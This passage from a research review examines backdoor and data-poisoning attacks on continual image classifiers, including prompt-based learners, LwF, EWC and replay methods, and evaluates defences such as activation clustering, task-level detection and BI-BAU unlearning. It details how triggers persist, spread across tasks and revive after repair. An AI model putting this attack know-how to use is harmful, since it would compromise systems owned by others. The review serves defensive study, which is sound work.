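Prompt-based learners store no images and keep the pre-trained network frozen, so poisoned data can only affect the parts they train, mainly the prompts and the output layer. In L2P, the first method of this kind, each prompt has a learned vector called a key. The frozen network turns an image into a feature vector, and the learner picks the prompts whose keys are most similar to that vector.

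The invented similarities below show how a trigger can change that choice. The learner uses the two best matches.

| Image | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Dog with trigger | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The learner selects prompts A and B for the clean dog image, but C and A for the triggered one. If poisoned training images have linked C with the attacker's class, the network may predict that class. The learner rarely selects C for clean images from later tasks, so training on them rarely changes C, and the link can persist.

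Nguyen, Tran and Ho (2024), in *Attack On Prompt*, found such a pattern in one of the learners they attacked. Triggered images were most similar to the key of one prompt, the same key that clean images matched least. Their attack was targeted and set in Class-IL, where a different supplier provided the data for each class. The attacker supplied one class, could not change its labels and did not know which learner would use the data.

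The attacker added a faint trigger to at most 25 images, which is 0.1% of the training images in ImageNet-R and 0.5% of those in CUB-200. Each collection has 200 classes, so 25 images would be about a fifth of the images in the class the attacker supplied for ImageNet-R and nearly all of them for CUB-200.

The table gives the attack success rate on ImageNet-R at the end of training, in percent, averaged over the images of all tasks. The target class came from the first task.

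| Learner | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 99.76 | 99.56 | 98.24 |
| DualPrompt | 99.57 | 99.26 | 96.17 |
| HiDe-Prompt | 98.65 | 94.66 | 93.79 |
| CODA-Prompt | 98.16 | 96.55 | 71.27 |

Clean accuracy changed by about one point at most. Against L2P with ten tasks, the trigger's success rate was 99.56% for a target class from the first task and 99.89% for one from the last, so the backdoor spread both forward and backward. Five poisoned images were enough for a success rate of 91.86%.

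These results are good evidence of a real backdoor, because learners trained without the poison never assigned a triggered image to the target class. An earlier version of the trigger failed this check. It fooled learners trained on clean data between 34% and 97% of the time, so it was working largely as an adversarial example.

Over 20 tasks, the attack succeeded least often against CODA-Prompt. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to CODA-Prompt's use of a weighted mixture of all its prompts for every image, which lets clean prompts influence the result even when the trigger is present. The attack may also have had an advantage against L2P and similar methods, because they designed the trigger on a learner that worked like L2P.

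Prompts do not preserve every backdoor. On CUB-200 split into five tasks, the success rate of Narcissus, an older attack, started high and fell to between 10% and 58%, depending on the learner and the data used to design the trigger. Nguyen and colleagues' attack ended above 99.9% in the same tests because they had designed its trigger to withstand further training.

### One poisoned task without stored images

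Other learners that store no images protect old knowledge with regularisation or distillation. Pawlak and colleagues tested two such methods, LwF and EWC, in Class-IL to measure how much one poisoned task could damage the others. The attacker blurred training images but left their labels correct, and did not plant a backdoor. The test images were sharp.

In the main tests, the network learned 50 classes of CIFAR-100 in the first task and ten in each of the next five. The attacker poisoned the fourth task, blurring images from either all ten of its classes or only five. The table gives LwF's final accuracy in percent. The figures for earlier tasks after poisoning are calculated from the other columns.

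| Training data | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 30.6 | 61.7 | 69.7 | 48.8 |
| Ten classes blurred | 17.3 | 45.5 | 68.6 | 39.1 |
| Five classes blurred | 23.5 | 44.3 | 62.3 | 39.9 |

Blurring all ten classes mainly harmed earlier tasks. LwF uses the new images to preserve old knowledge, and blurred ones are probably a worse substitute for the old data than sharp ones. Blurring only five did more harm to later tasks. The network could partly separate the classes by how blurred they were, and Pawlak and colleagues suspect that learning this shortcut interfered with later learning.

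EWC's average accuracy fell by only one or two points, from 33.9% to 32.9% and 31.8%. Without any poison, its accuracy on the earlier tasks was already below 18% and could not fall much further. The small drop therefore does not show that EWC resisted the poison well.

Stronger protection against forgetting shifted harm from later tasks to earlier ones. Under an attack that blurred five classes, Pawlak and colleagues made LwF's distillation ten times as strong. The loss on earlier tasks grew from 3.1 to 7.1 points, while the loss on later tasks shrank from 12.6 to 7.4. A network that changes less is harder to poison, but it also retains more old knowledge that the poison can damage.

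The blurring attack needs far more poisoned data than a backdoor. Blurring every image in five classes worked much better than blurring 80% of them, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' backdoor needed only a few poisoned images. Blur could in principle work as a trigger if the network learned to associate it with certain classes, but Pawlak and colleagues did not measure how the network classified blurred test images.

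They also repeated the attack on a learner with 2,000 stored images. Accuracy on earlier and later tasks barely changed, but when all ten classes were blurred, accuracy on the poisoned task fell from 42.9% to 0%. Training on blurred new images alongside sharp old ones probably taught the learner that only blurred images belonged to the new classes. Under joint training, accuracy on the poisoned classes similarly fell from 71.3% to 1.0%.

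### Which remedies carry the most risk

Pawlak and colleagues' results come closest to a direct comparison between learners with and without stored images, and the learners with stored images did better. But every stored image from earlier tasks was clean, because the attacker could poison only one task. A buffer filled by several untrusted suppliers could contain poisoned images from the start. The results also show only that stored images protect ordinary accuracy, not that they would stop a trigger from working on other tasks.

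The highest attack success rates measured in Class-IL are on prompt-based learners, but they come from an attack designed for those learners. The older attack faded on the same learners, so the rates do not prove that prompts preserve a backdoor better than replay does. The prompt methods all faced the same attack, and over 20 tasks those that select a few prompts for each image were more vulnerable than CODA-Prompt, which mixes all its prompts.

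For a simple backdoor that the attacker has not adapted to the learner, the strongest evidence points to replay as what carries the backdoor forward. In Zhong and colleagues' tests on digits, an early trigger spread widely under deep generative replay. But their study did not compare replay with regularisation in Class-IL, and Guo and colleagues' study probably did not either.

Generated replay is probably riskier than stored images when the generator reproduces the trigger well. The generator can put the trigger on classes the attacker did not tamper with. The owner also can't delete a poisoned image from a generator, as they could from a buffer. Regularisation methods such as EWC probably carry the least risk in Class-IL, but only because they preserve so little of what the network has learned.

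## Testing a learner for cross-task backdoors and defending it, 2018 to 2026

Most backdoor defences are designed for models that have finished training. The owner of such a model can recheck the training data, or at least collect some clean images of every class. The owner of a continual learner may be unable to do either, because the images from an earlier task may be gone by the time anyone suspects them.

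Methods that repair a model usually need clean data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 5% of the clean training data to the repair methods they compared. In Class-IL, those images would have to include the old classes, or the model would forget those classes during the repair.

Methods that filter training data usually assume that only a small part of it is poisoned. Pawlak and colleagues argue that this assumption is unsafe in continual learning, where one supplier may provide a whole task. The owner normally sets aside part of the new task for validation, so the validation images may be poisoned too. When Pawlak and colleagues blurred every training image in one task, LwF still did reasonably well on the blurred validation images. Its accuracy on sharp images of the same classes right after that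 task was 64.4%, compared with 78.9% without the attack. An owner with only blurred images would not see this drop and would not know what accuracy to expect on new classes.

A model that passes a test after one task may fail it after the next. The dormant backdoor of Jiang and colleagues did most of its damage only after the user had added classes. The owner therefore has to repeat the tests as the number of classes grows.

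### A cross-task test matrix

A tester can measure how far backdoors spread in a learner by planting them. For each task, the tester trains a separate network on the full sequence of tasks, poisoning only that task's data, and then measures the attack success rate on every task. This test shows how vulnerable a type of learner is, but it can't reveal a backdoor with an unknown trigger in a model already in use.

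The invented figures below are for a Class-IL learner with three tasks. Each row is one poisoned network, whose target label is the first class of the poisoned task. The first number in each cell is the attack success rate in percent. The second is how often a cleanly trained network assigns the same triggered images to the target class, and the third is the difference.

| Poisoned task | Tested on task 1 | Tested on task 2 | Tested on task 3 |
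|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 − 4 = 66 | 62 − 2 = 60 | 45 − 1 = 44 |
| 2 | 50 − 10 = 40 | 88 − 5 = 83 | 60 − 4 = 56 |
| 3 | 75 − 55 = 20 | 80 − 40 = 40 | 99 − 3 = 96 |

The diagonal shows how well the backdoor works on the task where the tester planted it. Figures to the right of the diagonal show forward spread, and those to the left show backward spread.

The clean network already assigns 55% of task 1 images carrying the task 3 trigger to the target class, because it has forgotten much of task 1 and is biased towards recent classes. Before this rate is subtracted, the task 3 trigger seems to work better on task 1 than the task 1 trigger does. The subtraction also removes any effect a trigger has by hiding part of the picture or acting as an adversarial example. Zhong and colleagues included a similar control, but they measured accuracy instead of the rate for one target label.

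Poisoning can also make a network favour the target class on ordinary images. To rule this out, the tester needs the rates for untriggered images as well. Suppose the poisoned network assigns 60% of untriggered task 1 images to the target class, and the clean network assigns 50%. The trigger then adds 15 points in the poisoned network and 5 in the clean one, so only

$$(75-60)-(55-50)=10$$

points are due to the backdoor itself. The other 10 of the 20 points in the table come from a general shift towards the target class.

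Three further comparisons answer different questions:

- A random pattern of the same size, tested on the poisoned network, shows whether the network responds to this trigger or to any unfamiliar mark.
- Joint training on the same poisoned images shows whether learning in sequence makes the backdoor spread more than it otherwise would.
- Repeating the matrix after every task shows whether a low final figure means that the backdoor never spread or that it spread and then faded.

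The poison should also have the same influence in every row, so the tester has to allow for replay methods that give later tasks less weight in the loss. The tester should also vary the random seed and the class order, since some classes are easier to confuse than others.

The matrix needs changes for the other settings. In Domain-IL, all rows can use the same target label. In Task-IL, a trigger can't produce a label from another task, so the cells off the diagonal should show the share of correct answers that the trigger turns into wrong ones.

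### Activation clustering, 2018 and 2023

Chen and colleagues introduced activation clustering in 2018 to detect poisoned training images from the activations they produce in the network. A network may classify both a genuine 0 and a triggered 7 as 0, but it uses different features for each, so their activations should differ.

Zhong and colleagues applied the method after each task, while its images were still available. They grouped the images by predicted class and recorded the activations in one of the network's last hidden layers. They then reduced each image's activations to two numbers and split each class into two clusters. A class looks suspicious if its clusters are well separated and one of them contains about as many images as are expected to be poisoned.

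The clustering defense was tested in Domain-IL on Permuted MNIST, using deep generative replay and poisoning the tenth task. The attacker added the checkerboard trigger to 3,000 images and labelled them 0. Class 0 had the best-separated clusters, and the average image of one cluster clearly showed the trigger. Of the 3,021 images in that cluster, 2,896 were poisoned.

$$\text{recall}=\frac{2896}{3000}=96.5\% \qquad \text{precision}=\frac{2896}{3021}=95.9\%$$

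The method thus missed 104 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 125 clean ones. The missed images are about 0.17% of the task, and in Zhong and colleagues' attacks, poisoning even 0.1% noticeably reduced every learner's accuracy on triggered images. Deleting the flagged images might therefore not be enough. They propose correcting the labels of the flagged images and fine-tuning the network on them, which should teach it to ignore the trigger. They don't report the attack success rate or the clean accuracy after this repair.

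The test was also fairly easy because the poisoned images made up about a third of everything labelled 0, alongside about 6,000 genuine 0s. Sixty poisoned images would make up only 1%, and the two clusters might then separate two ways of writing a 0 instead. The size check relies on the owner knowing roughly how much poison to expect. With generative replay, the owner would also have to repair the generator, which may have learned to draw the trigger.

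Zhong and colleagues did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about it. Zhu and colleagues describe two attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, that other researchers designed to get around defences that depend on this separation.

### Overpowering a faint trigger, 2023

Umer and Polikar had used triggers too faint for people to see, so inspecting the training images would not reveal them. In *Adversary Aware Continual Learning*, Umer (2023) proposed a defence that exploits this faintness. The owner also trains the learner with their own visible pattern, which should affect the network more strongly than the attacker's faint one.

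A journal article with the same title, *Adversary Aware Continual Learning*, explains that the defence aims to classify triggered images correctly. It doesn't try to detect the poisoned images, which stay in the training data. The owner doesn't need to know which task or class the attacker has targeted, or the shape, size or position of the trigger. This is an advantage over activation clustering, which can fail if it misses some of the poisoned images.

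Umer tested the defence on learners that replay stored or generated images, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The abstracts of the thesis and the article report a considerable improvement, but they don't name the setting, report how much the defence reduces clean accuracy, or mention a test against an attacker who knew of the defence.

Such an attacker could use a stronger trigger, since the defence relies on the attacker's pattern being weaker than the owner's. Umer and Polikar note that people can easily find visible triggers if they inspect the data, so the attacker would risk discovery. But a visible trigger may not look suspicious if it is an object in the scene, like Guo and colleagues' orange ball.

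### Detecting a poisoned task, 2025

In Pawlak and colleagues' defence, the owner accepts or rejects each task as a whole. The owner saves the network's weights before training on a task and afterwards checks how much the network has changed. If the change looks suspicious, the owner restores the saved weights and skips the task.

To measure the change, the method runs the new task's images through two versions of the network, one from before training and one from after. It averages the activations in each layer, measures how far each average has moved, and keeps a running total of these distances from layer to layer. The total rises more steeply for a poisoned task. The invented distances below are for a four-layer network.

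| Task | Distance in each layer | Running total | Angle of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 59° |
| Poisoned | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 7, 12 | 75° |

The angle is measured between the horizontal and a straight line from the first total to the last. In the clean task, the total rises by 5 over three steps, so the angle is arctan(5/3), or about 59°. To set the threshold, the owner trains several times on one early task, which must be clean, and chooses a value near the highest of the resulting angles.

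Pawlak and colleagues tested this in Class-IL on CIFAR-100, with learners that stored no images. The table shows two of the five thresholds they tried, in percent.

| Threshold | Fully blurred tasks detected | Half-blurred tasks detected | Clean tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile of the clean angles | 85 | 70 | 2.2 |
| 75th percentile | 95 | 80 | 20 |

The paper describes a test set in which 8% of the tasks were poisoned, but its published percentages fit 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones, which would make 31% of the tasks poisoned. The difference matters because false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when attacks are rare. If 10 of 1,000 tasks were half-blurred, the stricter threshold would catch about 7 of them and wrongly flag about 22 clean tasks.

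A false alarm is especially harmful in Class-IL, because a learner that skips a task can't recognise any of its classes. With ten clean tasks of ten classes each, a false alarm rate of 20% would remove 20 classes on average. Pawlak and colleagues report how many tasks the method detected but not how accurate the learners were after skipping them, so the loss of clean accuracy is unclear.

The paper tested the method on blurred images, not on triggers. Averaging activations over a whole task would hide much of the effect of a backdoor that appears in few images. If triggered images moved a layer's activations by 10 units but made up only 5% of the task, the average would move by 0.5. The paper also did not test an attacker who tried to stay below the threshold, although it points out that milder blurring does less damage and is harder to detect.

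### Forgetting on purpose, June 2026

If forgetting can erase a backdoor, a network's owner could try to make it forget only the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues treat this as continual learning with three tasks. The network first learns its ordinary task, then the backdoor, and finally a task designed to remove the backdoor.

The last task should change the weights that the backdoor depends on without affecting ordinary knowledge. The earlier formula for a small training step shows when this is possible. Suppose a network has two weights, a step size of 0.1 and a removal loss with slopes of 0 and −3. The backdoor's loss has slopes of 0 and 2, so it rises by 0.6 and the backdoor weakens. If the ordinary loss has slopes of 2 and 0, it doesn't change. If its slopes are 2 and 1, it rises by 0.3 because the backdoor and the ordinary task both depend on the second weight, so removing the backdoor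 also damages ordinary accuracy.

The owner doesn't know the trigger, so Zhu and colleagues' method, BI-BAU, alters clean images to imitate its effect. It searches for changes that make the backdoored network give a wrong answer while the original object stays recognisable. It then trains the network on these images with the correct labels. An EWC penalty protects the weights that matter for clean images. A second term does the reverse and penalises the network for staying close to its backdoored weights. If the importance values treat each weight separately, as in EWC, this term is

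$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_{b,i})^2}$$

where $\theta_{b,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ in the backdoored network and $F_i$ is its importance for the altered images. The term is 1 if no weight has moved and falls to 0.2 if the sum reaches 4.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18 and eight kinds of backdoor, the version that was not given the target label lowered the average attack success rate from 99.64% to 1.41%. Clean accuracy fell from 89.91% to 85.60%. The largest drop, from 88.81% to 78.29%, was for SIG, a clean-label attack. In such attacks, the trigger's features are harder to separate from ordinary ones.

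A backdoor can remain in a network even when the attack's success rate is low. In another test, Zhu and colleagues briefly retrained the repaired networks on data with a few poisoned images. The table gives averages, in percent, over ten attacks, including Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch. BTI-DBF tries to reconstruct the trigger, while SAU and PAM, like BI-BAU, fine-tune the network to remove the trigger's effect. In the last row, the defender had the real triggered images.

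| Repair | Clean accuracy | Success after repair | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.32 | 97.00 | |
| BTI-DBF | 85.91 | 25.49 | 68.33 |
| SAU | 84.42 | 10.83 | 77.73 |
| PAM | 83.14 | 12.86 | 45.18 |
| BI-BAU | 84.18 | 3.91 | 12.48 |
| With real triggers | 87.35 | 0.44 | 10.04 |

SAU seemed to remove most of the backdoors, but retraining raised the attack success rate from about 11% to 78%. Clean networks largely resisted the same retraining, so the repaired ones must have kept traces of the backdoors. Similarly, Hetherington and Seidenberg's network quickly relearned sums it seemed to have lost. The risk is greater for a continual learner because it keeps training, so a few poisoned images in a later task could revive a backdoor its owner thought was gone.

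Zhu and colleagues tested BI-BAU on fixed models, not in any of the three continual learning settings. They included attacks designed to evade other defences and tried to revive backdoors after the repair, but did not test a backdoor designed specifically to resist BI-BAU.

Getting enough clean data would be the main obstacle in Class-IL. Five percent of CIFAR-100 is 25 images per class, or 2,500 in total, slightly more than the 2,000 that many replay learners store. The owner would also have to be sure that those images were clean. Clean accuracy can fall much further with other networks. With a vision transformer and a backdoor that blends a pattern into the whole image, the same version of BI-BAU lowered it from 95.32% to 73.03%.

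### Purification and selective recovery, September 2026

Lin and colleagues combined several defences for learners that add a small "expert" for each task to a frozen, pre-trained network. To filter each new task's images, their method first sets aside those whose labels don't belong to the current task. It then splits each remaining class into two clusters, using the frozen network's features, and keeps the more varied cluster. They expected images with the same trigger to resemble each other more than ordinary images do.

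Clean classes also split into two clusters, so the method makes an exception and keeps the whole class if the smaller cluster contains more than 35% of the images and the class is not unusually large. But a clean class of 500 images might split into 350 similar images and 150 varied ones. The smaller cluster is then 30% of the class, so the method sets aside the 350 similar images.

To recover such images, the method trains the new expert on those it has kept and asks the most confident expert to label the rest. It accepts a new label only if the image would change that class's output weights in nearly the same direction as the class's average would. If $h$ is the list of features entering the output layer and $w_y$ the weights for class $y$, the slope is

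$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_y}=(q_y-1)\,h$$

The factor $q_y-1$ is negative for both the image and the average, so comparing the directions of their slopes is the same as comparing the directions of their features. The recovery step therefore checks whether an image resembles its assigned class, and the slopes add no evidence beyond the features.

At test time, the method chooses the expert whose class averages are closest to the image in the frozen network's features. This replaces choosing the most confident expert, a rule that a trigger could exploit. In one test, the change lowered the attack success rate from 1.47% to 0.07%.

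Lin and colleagues tested the full method in Class-IL, with 5% of every task poisoned. They used *BadNets*, Guo and colleagues' latent attack, and CBACL, another attack designed to last in continual learning. The table gives the *BadNets* results in percent, each from a single run.

| Images | Clean accuracy, clean training data | Clean accuracy, poisoned data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
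| CIFAR-10 | 99.30 | 99.10 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.20 | 90.94 | 0.07 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 93.45 | 91.19 | 0.15 |

None of the attacks had a success rate above 1.20%. Over three runs on CIFAR-100, adding the defence to the unprotected experts cut the average success rate from 27.54% to 0.08% and raised clean accuracy from 89.87% to 91.16%.

These are the strongest published results of any Class-IL defence discussed here, but the label check may account for much of the success. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, every poisoned image had the label 0, which belongs to the first task, so the check alone would have caught all the poison in the other four tasks. If the main tests also used one target label throughout, the check would have caught the poison in nine of the ten CIFAR-100 tasks. It would catch nothing in an attack like Zhong and colleagues', where the false labels belonged to the current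 task.

The comparison with other methods is also weak. Lin and colleagues trained their own method for six passes over each task but set the others to one. Plain fine-tuning, one of the other defences, scored 39.19% on CIFAR-100 with clean data but 74.44% with *BadNets* poison, so some of the baselines look unreliable.

Their own tests leave it unclear whether the recovery step is needed. In one series, adding it raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 61.78% to 90.67%. In another, the method scored 91.36% without it, slightly more than with it.

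Lin and colleagues did not test attackers who knew of the defence, and they acknowledge that such attackers might shape the features to avoid the filter. Clean-label poison could be a particular problem because its images are correctly labelled. Mislabelled poison could also get past the filter if the frozen network barely responds to the trigger. A mixture of dogs, trucks and birds labelled "cat" would then be more varied than the real cats, and the method would keep the poisoned cluster.

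### Checking where data and weights come from

Records of who supplied each image can help when these methods fail. In the attack by Nguyen and colleagues, the target was the class that the attacker supplied, so if a test revealed the target label, the owner could identify the attacker from the records. Attacks with false labels are harder to trace, but the owner could still look up who had supplied images with the target label.

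Stored exemplars need the same records, so that an owner who later distrusts a supplier can delete its images from the buffer and they are no longer replayed. Deleting them does not undo what the network has already learned from them, so checking images before storing them is safer.

An owner who saved a copy of the weights before the suspicious task can undo that task by restoring them. But if the owner discovers after the eighth task that the third was poisoned, restoring the earlier weights also erases what the model learned from tasks four to eight. Relearning those tasks requires their data, which the owner may no longer have.

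Pre-trained weights may already contain a backdoor, so Zhu and colleagues suggest cleaning a downloaded model before fine-tuning it. The risk also applies to Lin and colleagues' defence, which uses public weights for the frozen network that filters the images and chooses the experts. A backdoor in those weights could affect both steps in every task. Checking that the downloaded file matches the published one would not help if the publisher had planted the backdoor.
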